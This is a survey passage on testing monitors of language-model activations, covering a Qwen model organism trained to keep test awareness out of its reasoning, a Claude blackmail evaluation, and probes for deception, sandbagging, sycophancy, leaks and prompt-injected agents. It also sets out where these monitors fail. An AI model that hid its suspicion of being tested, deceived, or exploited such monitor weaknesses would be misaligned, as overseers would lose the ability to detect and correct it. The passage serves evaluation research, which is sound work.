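These results show that the measure moves in the right direction, but not that its values are correct. The percentage depends partly on an arbitrary choice of how many tokens to sample. Suppose that 1% of the descriptions in every transcript mention an evaluation, independently of one another. Sampling 50 tokens would flag about 40% of the transcripts, while sampling 200 would flag about 87%, although the model's state is the same. A rate of 20% therefore does not mean that Claude suspected a test 20% of the time. The researchers recommend using the measure only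 for comparisons.

The measure was clearly too low on one evaluation, a scenario that gave Claude an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. Claude's own text mentioned a test more often than the verbaliser's descriptions did. Each mention took up a small part of a response several thousand tokens long, so a random sample of tokens could easily miss it. But even the descriptions of tokens near a mention showed no sign that Claude was aware of a test.

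The manipulations also don't show where the verbaliser got its information. Real conversations and realistic prompts contain different words from tests, so a monitor that only recovered the text could show the same changes. Adding a pattern to the activations doesn't change the prompt, but the pattern came from a prompt about testing, so the verbaliser might have detected that topic without the model believing it was being tested.

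### A marker for unspoken recognition

A manipulation lets researchers predict how one group of transcripts should differ from another, but it does not give a correct answer for any single prompt. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a model to provide one.

A comparison by the AI Security Institute shows why a model's remarks about being tested are a poor substitute for knowing whether it suspects a test. When testers asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 brought up the possibility unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Asking afterwards does not establish what the model suspected during the interaction either, because the question may prompt a suspicion that the model did not have before.

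The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 fictional documents about a company whose X100 models print the symbol § whenever they believe that someone is evaluating them. After this training, Qwen printed the symbol but also reasoned at length about whether it was in a test. The researchers then had another model remove the passages about being tested from Qwen's reasoning, and trained Qwen to prefer the edited versions. After that, Qwen usually left its suspicion out of its reasoning but still printed the symbol in its reply.

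When its instructions identified it as an X100 model, the model printed the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU (a standard multiple-choice exam), 14.8% of real user conversations and 5.0% of harmful requests from a safety benchmark. Adding a statement that it was being evaluated raised the rate on harmful requests to 94.3%. A statement that it was not being evaluated lowered the rate to below 1% on every dataset where the researchers tried it.

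The symbol therefore depends on whether the model treats the situation as an evaluation, but it captures only some kinds of recognition. It tended to appear on prompts where the original model had remarked that a question was test-like, with a rank correlation of 0.42. The correlation was slightly negative for remarks that a request seemed intended to test the model. The symbol stayed rare on simulated agent tasks, even when the instructions described the task as an evaluation.

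Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether monitors could predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They used linear probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian Lens, the word-listing technique behind Anthropic's "spider" example. All three came from the original model, so none could have learned what the symbol meant. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each monitor on activations from just before the reasoning began.

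| Test prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real user conversations | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Evaluation-awareness benchmark (EvalAwareBench) | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Evaluation-awareness prompts (Triggers) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

These figures are probably too high, because the researchers looked at the results before picking the best of ten probes, the best of 22 Jacobian Lens scores and the best of 18 ways of questioning the oracle. The reasoning problems are also a poor test, because each prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make" and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. The oracle's training seems to have added little, since the untrained model reached a median of 0.58 with its own best question.

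Using later activations did not solve the problem, although a monitor might fail at this early point because the model recognises the test only later, while reasoning. On the user conversations and the Triggers prompts, the probes fell to near chance further into the reasoning.

These results are compatible with those for Claude, because a monitor can detect that tests raise more suspicion than real use on average without being able to tell which prompts raised it. The study covers one model with one training recipe and did not include an NLA. The symbol is also an outward sign of the state, and awareness without such a sign could be harder to detect.

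### Choosing a test

The right kind of case depends on the claim that a tester wants to make about a monitor.

| Kind of case | What the tester knows | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secret-word models | The word that the model learned | That a monitor can name something absent from the prompt | That a wrong answer is the monitor's fault, since the activation may not encode the word |
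| Organisms with checked beliefs | A belief that appears in the reasoning and carries over to new tasks | Whether a detector works on lies that come from training | Whether it works on lies that no current method can verify |
| Manipulations | Whether the state should be more or less likely | That a measure moves in the right direction, even on a model without special training | How common the state is, or whether a single report is right |
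| The § organism | Whether the model signalled recognition on each prompt | How well a monitor tells individual prompts apart | Whether it detects recognition that has no outward sign or does not depend on test-like questions |

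## Scoring accuracy, confidence and false alarms

Most of the test results so far are AUROCs or balanced accuracies. These measures don't depend on how common the monitored state is, so they don't show what share of a monitor's alarms will be correct in use.

### When the monitored state is rare

Suppose a monitor flags 95% of deceptive responses and 1% of honest ones, and one response in 1,000 is deceptive. In 100,000 responses, the expected counts are:

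| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9%. This share is the monitor's precision. If π is the share of responses that are deceptive (the base rate), TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

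On a test set where half the examples are deceptive, the same monitor would have a precision of 99%. Its AUROC would not change, because AUROC compares one positive example with one negative example at a time, regardless of how many there are of each.

When the monitored state is rare, reducing false alarms raises precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly deceptive, far more than catching more cases does. If 1 in 1,000 responses is deceptive, a monitor that catches 95% of them and flags 1% of honest responses has a precision of 8.7%. Catching every deceptive response would raise that to only 9.1%, while flagging just 0.1% of honest responses would raise it to 49%.

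Whether 9% precision is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. Someone who reads the flagged responses will find a deceptive one in about every 12, compared with one in every 1,000 among all responses, which may be worth the time. A system that blocks every flagged response will stop more than ten honest ones for each deceptive one. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates, because users rarely know the true one. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, such as large money transfers, which can raise the base rate.

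Published tests seldom do this. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over or that behave abnormally. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. The paper's own detectors use records of an agent's tool calls instead of its activations, but the same arithmetic applies. One detector, with an AUROC of 0.879, had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of sessions contained an attack, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. By the formula above, its precision would be 0.4% if one session in 1,000 contained an attack. With the attack rate held at 2%, changing the proportion of harmless sessions that were hard to classify moved precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. A false positive rate is therefore informative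 only if the negative examples resemble those the monitor will receive in use.

### Setting a threshold

To limit the false alarm rate, a tester collects scores for examples known to be negative and picks a threshold that only the permitted share exceed. With 1,000 honest responses and a limit of 1%, the threshold is the eleventh-highest score, which leaves ten scores above it. The tester then counts how many deceptive responses in a separate test set score above the threshold. Tyagi and Heimersheim note that, where monitoring is costly, the share caught at a 1% false positive rate can matter more than the AUROC.

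A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss most deception when few false alarms are allowed. For example, a monitor might score 100 honest responses and 50 deceptive ones, with eight of the honest responses scoring above all the deceptive ones and the other 92 scoring below them. Its AUROC would be 0.92, but it would catch none of the deception at a threshold that allows five false alarms and all of it at one that allows ten.

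*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar result. An AI agent read a tool result containing an attacker's instructions, and probes used the agent's activations to predict whether it would follow them. The agent tried each task ten times. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once. Gao had decided in advance that the test needed 40 such cases, so the result is more a warning than a precise estimate. Monitors that combined activations with visible text did better at detecting high-stakes requests and predicting refusals. Their AUROCs were 0.957 and 0.935, and at the 5% thresholds they caught 64% and 72% of cases, respectively.

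The way Gao counted false alarms partly explains why the monitor missed cases despite an AUROC of 0.92. The AUROC was calculated on single attempts, but the 5% limit applied to whole tasks, and a high score on any one harmless attempt counted as a false alarm for the task. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% for five attempts, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Keeping the false alarm rate at 5% per task therefore requires a much stricter threshold than keeping it at 5% per attempt.

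False alarms often cluster in the same tasks, so the formula can overstate the problem. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a probe for detecting when agents are about to leak information. The probe flagged 5.5% of calls in episodes where the agent refused to leak, and 24% of all the calls it flagged were real leaks. If each alarm sends one call to a reviewer, the alarm rate per call measures the workload. If an alarm halts the agent, the tester has to choose a threshold that limits the share of episodes interrupted, using episodes that the probe was not trained on.

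The threshold is also an estimate, and setting a strict one requires many honest responses. Suppose a tester sets it at the highest score among m honest responses. The true false positive rate can exceed 5% only if all m responses missed the top 5% of honest scores, which has probability 0.95ᵐ. This falls below 5% when m reaches 59, so Gao gives 59 as the minimum for 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%. The same calculation gives 299 responses for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

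These examples must be independent, so ten responses to one prompt do not count as ten. In another of Gao's tests, the probe's AUROC was 0.874, but there were only 23 independent negatives. Gao set no threshold because even a 10% limit on false alarms requires 29. The examples must also resemble the inputs the monitor will later receive. In the test with the attacker's instructions, thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave 19% to 20%.

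### Calibration error

When a monitor attaches a confidence to each report, the user needs to know whether to read it as a probability. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. A tester groups the reports by stated confidence, finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of right reports in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Here is an example with 100 reports:

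| Stated confidence | Reports | Right | Share right | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 10 points |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0 points |

The calibration error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 13 points, or 0.13.

A monitor can be calibrated without telling one case from another. Here, attaching 54% confidence to every report would bring the calibration error to zero. *Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) compares this to a weather forecaster who announces the average chance of rain every day. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) describes the opposite case, a model that is right 80% of the time and states 95% confidence when right and 60% when wrong. Its calibration error is 0.16, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

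Testers therefore also need an AUROC for correctness, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

### Five ways to get a confidence from an activation oracle

Torrielli used both measures to compare five ways of getting a confidence estimate from an activation oracle on the secret-word task. Torrielli tested each of four oracles, built on models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, on 6,000 cases per method, covering every combination of 20 secret words, 100 prompts to the secret-keeping model and three wordings of the question to the oracle. Apart from the activations, the oracle's input was the same for all 20 words, so an oracle that didn't use the activations could be right at most 5% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 17% to 65%, depending on the oracle, the method and its settings.

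The table gives the lowest and highest results across the four oracles. The agreement method appears at its default setting.

| Method | Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC for correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forced choice | Probability of each of the 20 candidate words, rescaled to add up to 1 | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement | Share of 20 sampled answers that give the most common word | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
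| Answer probability | Probability of the word the oracle wrote | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Fixed labels | Probability of "very high" among five confidence labels | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Written number | A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

#### Why forced choice did best

Forced choice, where the oracle can choose only among the 20 candidate words, had the highest accuracy and AUROC on every oracle. When the oracles wrote freely, at least 98% of their wrong answers named none of the candidates. They wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", or nothing. Such generic words take probability away from the right answer. Suppose an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 0.30, "moon" 0.12 and the other 19 candidates 0.08 in total. It will most likely answer "secret" when writing freely. Under forced choice, it picks "moon" with a confidence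 of 0.12 / 0.20 = 60%.

When an oracle's free answer named no candidate, its forced choice was correct 32% to 48% of the time. The forced choice was also correct in about a quarter of the cases where none of the 20 sampled answers contained the secret word. The oracles had therefore extracted more from the activations than their written answers showed. For every oracle, at least 90% of the most confident half of forced choices were correct.

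Forced choice requires a list of candidates that includes the right answer, and an auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal has no such list. If the right answer is missing, the method still produces one of the candidates, and the confidences still add up to 1.

#### Why agreement came next

For free-text answers, Torrielli recommends measuring confidence by agreement, which is the share of 20 sampled responses that give the same answer. An oracle can word the same answer in many ways, so the probability of one exact wording understates how likely the oracle is to give that answer. Agreement counts all the wordings together.

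The result depends on the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied, so they agree less. The best temperature for each oracle was between 1.0 and 2.0, and gave a calibration error between 0.04 and 0.12. Five labelled secret words were enough to find a temperature close to the best.

Agreement's advantage over the answer probability is mainly better calibration. The answer probability ranked answers about as well and needed one generation instead of twenty. With enough labelled examples, a user can rescale it to match the observed accuracy. When an auditor has no labels or candidates, Torrielli considers ranking more important than calibration, because the auditor will check the most confident answers first.

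#### Why the written number was useless

The oracles almost always reported high confidence. The one built on Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" essentially every time, and the one built on Qwen3.6-27B was on average more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. Torrielli suggests the oracles inherit this tendency from the chat models they are built on, which also report high confidence whether or not they are right.

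The results for the fixed labels support this explanation. "Very high" was the most probable label in nearly every case, but its probability tended to be higher when the answer was right. The oracles' output probabilities therefore contained information about their uncertainty that was missing from the written numbers.

Rescaling can make a confidence score look calibrated even when its ranking of cases is close to chance. On the oracle built on Qwen3-8B, fitting a correction to half of the cases lowered the calibration error on the other half from 0.58 to 0.01, but it could not improve the ranking. The correction worked much less well on new secret words. When Torrielli fitted it on ten words and tested it on the other ten, the error was 0.22.

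Differences between words explain much of this. With the agreement method, the same oracle was right 83% of the time for "moon" and 12% for "rock", so a confidence that matches the average can be far off for a particular secret. The 6,000 cases involve only 20 secrets, so they are less informative than 6,000 independent cases would be. When Torrielli repeatedly resampled whole words to check for this, the main comparisons between methods almost always came out the same. But all four oracles use the training recipe of Karvonen and colleagues, and other recipes might change the ranking.

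### How psychologists score confidence

Psychologists face a similar problem when they ask people how sure they are. They call the answer to a task the type 1 decision and the judgement of whether that answer is right the type 2 decision. Fleming and Dolan (2012), in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, stress that any measure of type 2 decisions requires a separate measure of type 1 decisions.

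For a task with two possible answers, the standard measure of type 1 performance is d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If someone answers "right" for 84% of dots that move right and 16% of dots that move left, the two z values are about 1 and −1, so d′ is about 2.

Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the person's pattern of confidence ratings. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1, the M-ratio is 0.5, and the person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only as well as that of an ideal observer whose d′ is 1.

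The AUROC for correctness cannot show this difference. An ideal observer with no preference for either answer has an AUROC of about 0.66 if its d′ is 1 and about 0.80 if its d′ is 2. If two people both score 0.66, the one with a d′ of 1 has made full use of the available evidence and has an M-ratio of 1, while the one with a d′ of 2 has an M-ratio of 0.5.

AUROC and M-ratio can rank systems in opposite orders. Servajean and Servajean (2026, *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*) had three language models rate their confidence on tasks with two possible answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had a higher AUROC on judging whether sentences were positive or negative than Mistral-Medium-2508 had on judging whether sentences were spoken or written. But DeepSeek's M-ratio was lower, because its AUROC advantage partly reflected a higher d′.

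#### How good the measures are

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures on six large human datasets. When Rahnev made the confidence ratings slightly less informative, by lowering some on right answers and raising some on wrong ones, all 17 scores fell, as they should.

The measures differed more when the task became easier. A better view of a stimulus should not change how well people can judge their own answers, yet meta-d′ and the AUROC both rose steeply. For meta-d′, the effect size (the change in standard deviations) was 2.47. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio, which fell only slightly (−0.18). Subtracting d′ instead overcorrected (−0.58). No measure was best on every test. Rahnev still recommends the M-ratio as a default, although it becomes unstable when d′ is close to zero.

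Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, had earlier found that the M-ratio has low test-retest reliability. With fewer than 400 trials per person, two measurements of the same people had a correlation of 0.6 or less. Rahnev points out that the two measurements were interleaved halves of the same data, so the low correlation reflects measurement noise, not day-to-day changes.

Rahnev found that the two halves of the data agreed well when the data came from one experimental condition at a time, with a correlation of at least 0.83 for every measure at 100 trials. Agreement across days was much worse. In the only suitable dataset, with 70 people tested over six days, the reliability of the M-ratio was 0.42 even with 400 trials per day, compared with 0.84 for d′.

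A monitor with fixed weights does not change from day to day, but with too few trials its score is as noisy as a person's. Mixing easy and hard trials is likely to be a worse problem for monitors. Guggenmos notes that this mixing inflates the M-ratio, because people can be less confident on hard trials. A monitor that detected only a question's difficulty could score well on a mixed test in the same way.

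### Which monitors these measures suit

The M-ratio suits a monitor that judges whether another network has answered a two-choice question correctly. The monitored network's answer is the type 1 decision, and the monitor's judgement is the type 2 decision. Examples include the second-order networks that bet on another network's answers and a probe that predicts whether a language model is right about a true-or-false question.

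According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a ratio above 1 indicates that the confidence uses information beyond what determined the answer. Rahnev warns against assuming this, because a mix of easy and hard questions can also push the ratio above 1.

The M-ratio does not work for open-ended questions because, as Cacioli explains, there is no two-way decision from which to compute d′. Forcing the data into the formula makes d′ and meta-d′ depend on the same table of right and wrong answers, so their ratio stays close to 1 regardless of the quality of the confidence scores.

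Cacioli instead uses a measure from Dayan, the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence ratings remove. In one of Dayan's examples, a person got 855 of 998 answers right, including 415 of the 420 given with high confidence and 440 of the 578 given with low confidence. Without the confidence ratings, the uncertainty about whether an answer is right is 0.593 bits (a bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss). With them, the average uncertainty is 0.499 bits, so the ratings remove 0.094 bits, or 16% of the total.

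Marking errors can make any of these scores wrong. In the first two versions of Cacioli's study, an automatic marker missed 53% of one model's right answers, mostly because it did not recognise them inside longer sentences. After Cacioli corrected the marking, the model whose confidence had seemed the most informative dropped from first to third of four.

Safety researchers mostly want monitors that detect deception, a suspicion of being tested or a belief about the user. This is a first-order task, separate from judging whether an answer is right.

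| Monitor | Type 1 decision | Type 2 decision | Suitable scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe that predicts whether a model's true-or-false answer is right | The model's answer | The probe's prediction | M-ratio, AUROC for correctness |
| Oracle that names a secret word and gives a confidence | The oracle's answer | The oracle's confidence | Calibration error, AUROC for correctness, share of uncertainty removed |
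| Probe that detects deception | The probe's own verdict | None, unless it also rates its confidence in that verdict | AUROC or d′, true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, precision |

Dividing a deception probe's d′ by the monitored model's d′ on a quiz would be meaningless, because the probe is not judging the quiz answers. In *The future of metacognition research*, Katyal and Fleming (2024) warn psychologists against a similar mistake, applying meta-d′ to kinds of self-knowledge that it does not track. Someone can be more or less sure of feeling sad, for example, but no outside standard shows whether they are right. Katyal and Fleming suggest testing whether such judgements are at least consistent. In one experiment, hungry people chose between snacks and later bid money for each one. Their choices matched their bids more closely when they had felt sure of the choice.

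When the monitored model's beliefs are unknown, a monitor's consistency is easier to test than its accuracy, but consistency is a much weaker standard. The Gemma-2-9B oracle that wrote "100" almost every time was consistent but right in only 22% of cases.

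## Testing whether a report comes from the activations or from the text

A monitor that is a capable language model can report an internal state correctly without having read that state from the activations. It might reconstruct the input text from the activations (text inversion) and base its answer on that text. It might also recognise a name or topic and fill in the rest from its own knowledge, or guess from the wording of the question. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ask whether these monitors provide information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model, which they call privileged information.

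### How well a model does with only the text

Li and colleagues started with a benchmark that earlier researchers had used to show that verbalisers work. The monitored model reads a snippet such as "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and the verbaliser has to name the official currency from the activations. In other questions, it has to name the country a dish comes from, the sport an athlete plays or the company that makes a product. For comparison, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the same model the snippet and the question, but not the activations.

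| Method | Average score, Llama 3.1 8B | Average score, Ministral 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbaliser trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes (untrained) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The Patchscopes scores are unstable. When the researchers ran the Llama test one case after another instead of in parallel, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

The trained verbaliser may still have used the activations, but a score of 0.64 on this benchmark is no evidence of privileged information, because the comparison shows that the text is enough to reach it.

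Li and colleagues next tested whether text inversion could produce such a score. They trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct text from activations. Given the activations of every token at one layer, it reproduced the benchmark snippets almost word for word. An ordinary Llama that read only these reconstructions averaged 0.64 on the questions. Text inversion could therefore explain the verbaliser's whole score, although the experiment does not show that the verbaliser works this way.

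### When the monitor and the monitored model know different facts

If a monitor and the model it reads have learned the same facts, a correct answer could come from either. To separate the two, Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a home country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They trained the monitored model, but not the verbaliser that reads it, on 500 biographies and interviews per person.

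The researchers used three versions of the facts. In the first, the facts matched stereotypes, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. In the second, the researchers shuffled the facts between people, so Aziz came from France and liked skiing. The third used made-up names and facts, such as Gravos Brixuna from Veloria, who liked Zephyrball. The monitored model then read only a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the verbaliser had to state each attribute from the activations.

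With the stereotyped facts, the trained verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time, twice as often as the text-only model. With the shuffled facts, its accuracy fell to 3%, but 94% of its answers matched the stereotyped facts. The verbaliser was naming the country that the person's name suggested, although the monitored model had learned a different one. Testing with the stereotyped facts alone would not have revealed this.

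With the made-up facts, the verbaliser scored zero on all six attributes. The monitored model had learned these facts, since it recalled the right country 86% of the time when prompted directly. But as with the secret-word models, the activations may not encode what the model learned, because a model that has just read "My name is Gravos Brixuna" has little need to retrieve his favourite board game. In a related test with 200 made-up people, a linear probe trained on the activations averaged only 0.25, about the same as a verbaliser that had learned facts of the same kind. The verbaliser may therefore have scored zero partly because the activations lacked the information. The shuffled result is harder to explain this way, because the verbaliser should not have named a country even if the activations did not encode one.

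Li and colleagues also reversed the mismatch by teaching the made-up facts to the verbaliser and not to the monitored model. A faithful verbaliser should have had nothing to report, but this one averaged 0.27. Each attribute had up to ten possible values, so guessing would explain some of this. The verbaliser probably got the rest by recovering the name and then recalling the facts from its own training.

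Some verbalisers may not fail in these ways. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles, trained on more varied data, could recover biographical facts that a model had learned in training but that were not in its prompt.

### Activation oracles on tasks where the text does not help

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models on tasks closer to safety work in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. They asked the oracles what the model was uncertain about or considering at 77 points in its reasoning about maths, physics and logic problems. A language model judged 49.4% of the answers vague or generic, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations", which could apply to almost any maths problem.

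The oracle's more specific answers were often invented. When the monitored model was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle, the oracle's answer included arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". On a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, its answer included eggs laid by two hens.

Jakkli and colleagues then designed three tasks in which recovering nearby text would not help. In the first, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it. The oracle gave "the number 10" for problems whose answers ranged from −8369 to 2408.

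The second task was to detect sycophancy in cases where the monitored model had changed its answer to suit the user but never mentioned the user's preference in its reasoning. The oracle's AUROC was 0.60 at best. Bauer and colleagues dispute this result. On a similar task, they found that the original oracle's yes-or-no answers were right only half the time, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. Comparing its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. If Jakkli and colleagues calculated their AUROC from the written answers, they may have missed a signal in the oracle's probabilities.

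The third task changed the problem the monitored model was solving but kept the text at the tested positions the same. The model received either a complete problem, such as one giving a swimming pool's length and width, or a version that gave only the pool's area. The researchers inserted the same neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", into its reasoning on both versions and gave the oracle the activations from those phrases. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing. It never identified what was missing. This is strong evidence that the oracle relied on the words, but it would take a probe to confirm that the activations at those phrases encoded the difference.

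Oracles did somewhat better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of their answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after the researchers removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text. In 15 cases, the researchers edited the earlier reasoning to give the model a different reason to change course, without changing the tokens that the oracle read. The oracle's answer changed to match the new reason in eight cases, but all eight answers repeated a keyword from just before those tokens.

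One test did show that oracles can detect something absent from the text. Jakkli and colleagues added a "pirate" pattern to a model's activations that was too weak to noticeably change its reply. A language model that read the reply found nothing unusual, but the oracle described the model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea". They suggest that training a model to keep a secret may add a similarly consistent pattern to its activations. This could explain why oracles do better on such models than on ordinary reasoning.

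### How much the answer depends on the question

Simple changes in how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worded questions to their oracles produced the ten-point shifts. When a model had deliberately done badly on a task, they asked in one version, "Why did the assistant answer with this?" In another, they asked whether it had answered that way "out of ethical concern", which already suggests an explanation.

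Li and colleagues tested rewording on the currency, food and sport questions. Four harmless paraphrases lowered the trained verbaliser's accuracy by 0.044 on average, though one of them reduced the score on dishes' countries of origin by as much as 60%. False suggestions did more damage. When the question about the New Zealand coin included the claim that the currency must be the shekel, the verbaliser replied that it "is indeed the Shekel". A more tentative suggestion, that it might be the forint, did not mislead it. Li and colleagues note that verbalisers were more likely to reject false suggestions about well-known subjects. This is a problem for auditors, who usually ask about things nobody knows yet.

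### A set of controls

These experiments suggest five controls for anyone evaluating a monitor that answers in words.

| Control | What the tester does | Result that counts against the monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | Gives an ordinary language model the text and the same question | It does as well as the monitor |
| No activations | Asks the monitor the question without any activations | Its accuracy does not fall |
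| Swapped activations | Gives the monitor activations from a different case | Its answers stay the same |
| Knowledge mismatch | Teaches the monitored model facts that contradict the monitor's | Its answers match its own facts |
| Reworded questions | Paraphrases the question, reverses the options or adds a false suggestion | Its answers change with the wording |

#### Text only

The result depends on how much text the comparison model sees. In a test by Jakkli and colleagues, a language model correctly explained none of 181 changes of course when it saw only the tokens whose activations the oracle had read, and 51 when it also saw the user's prompt. To find out whether a monitor is worth using, the tester should give the comparison model the whole transcript, since a user could read that instead of the monitor's report.

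A fair test also has to give the monitor enough activations. On a similar task, Bauer and colleagues' judge gave the original oracle's explanations 1.26 out of 5 when the oracle read one activation and 2.10 when it read the last 50. The oracle matched a text-only model at about 20 activations and beat it at 50, so a test with a single activation would have wrongly suggested that the text-only model was better.

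#### No activations

This control is easy to run. Jakkli and colleagues used it when they asked an oracle whether a Chinese model was hiding information about three censored topics. The oracle detected censorship in five of nine attempts with the activations and in seven of nine without them. The oracle had started as a copy of a Qwen model and already knew the censored facts, and its training seems to have made it more willing to discuss them. Nine attempts are too few to show that the activations made it worse, but there is no sign that they helped. The conference version of the study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends this control as standard, along with tasks that text inversion cannot solve.

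#### Swapped activations

Swapping shows how often a monitor would give the correct answer for one case when reading a different case. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on models that each hid a different secret word. For one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with other secrets. Even when the secret is "book", a description that mentions the word is therefore only weak evidence of it.

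Replacing the activation with random numbers is also a useful test. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) describes controls of this kind for a different problem, moving activations from one model to another. Reinserting a model's own activations left its accuracy unchanged, so the insertion procedure did no harm. Random vectors of the same length reduced accuracy to zero, and activations from the wrong examples also ruined it. For a monitor, random vectors would show whether any input of the right size produces the answer, and mismatched activations would show whether the answer depends on the particular case.

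The most informative swap changes the internal state but keeps the text the same. Ordinary swaps change both, so a monitor that relied entirely on text inversion would pass them. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave identical prompts to models trained to hide "moon", "ship" or "snow", none of which appeared in the prompts. On this shared text, NLA descriptions named the model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of token positions and another model's at no more than 2.8%. Text inversion cannot produce different answers from the same text, so the descriptions must have drawn on differences between the models' activations.

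This is the best evidence here that a verbaliser can read something other than the input, but it comes from models trained to keep a secret. It does not show that the same verbaliser could read a short-lived internal state in an ordinary model.

#### Knowledge mismatch

The tester should score every answer twice, first against the facts the monitored model learned and then against the facts the monitor learned, as Li and colleagues did with the shuffled facts. The second score can help show whether wrong answers come from what the monitor itself learned.

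Using a monitor from a different model family is a less reliable way to create a mismatch, because the monitor may fail by misreading unfamiliar activations. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral verbaliser on Llama's activations, it scored zero on currencies, compared with 0.79 for a Llama verbaliser. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports better results with a method designed to work across model families. Its verbaliser was still usually worse than a same-family verbaliser at specific facts, but sometimes matched it on broad meaning.

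#### Reworded questions

The order of the options can affect an oracle's answer. Donnelly and colleagues asked their oracle whether the model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then asked again with the options reversed and averaged the two scores. Averaging reduces the effect of order but can hide how large it is, so testers should also report the separate scores. Bauer and colleagues found that changes in wording affected AUROC much less than accuracy. Part of the apparent sensitivity to wording may therefore come from a shift in how readily the oracle says "yes", which a new threshold could correct.

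### Whether a single activation prevents these problems

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that an NLA is less prone to adding its own inferences than a model that sees the whole transcript, because its verbaliser reads one activation at a time and so has fewer clues to combine. They do not rule out such inferences.

Li and colleagues' results support part of this argument. Their reconstructions from a single activation kept the general shape of a sentence but lost details. For example, the date in "Released in the United States on May 2, 2003" became September 23, 2003. A verbaliser limited to one activation would therefore struggle to copy the text exactly. NLA descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word, but they are too short to reproduce a long input.

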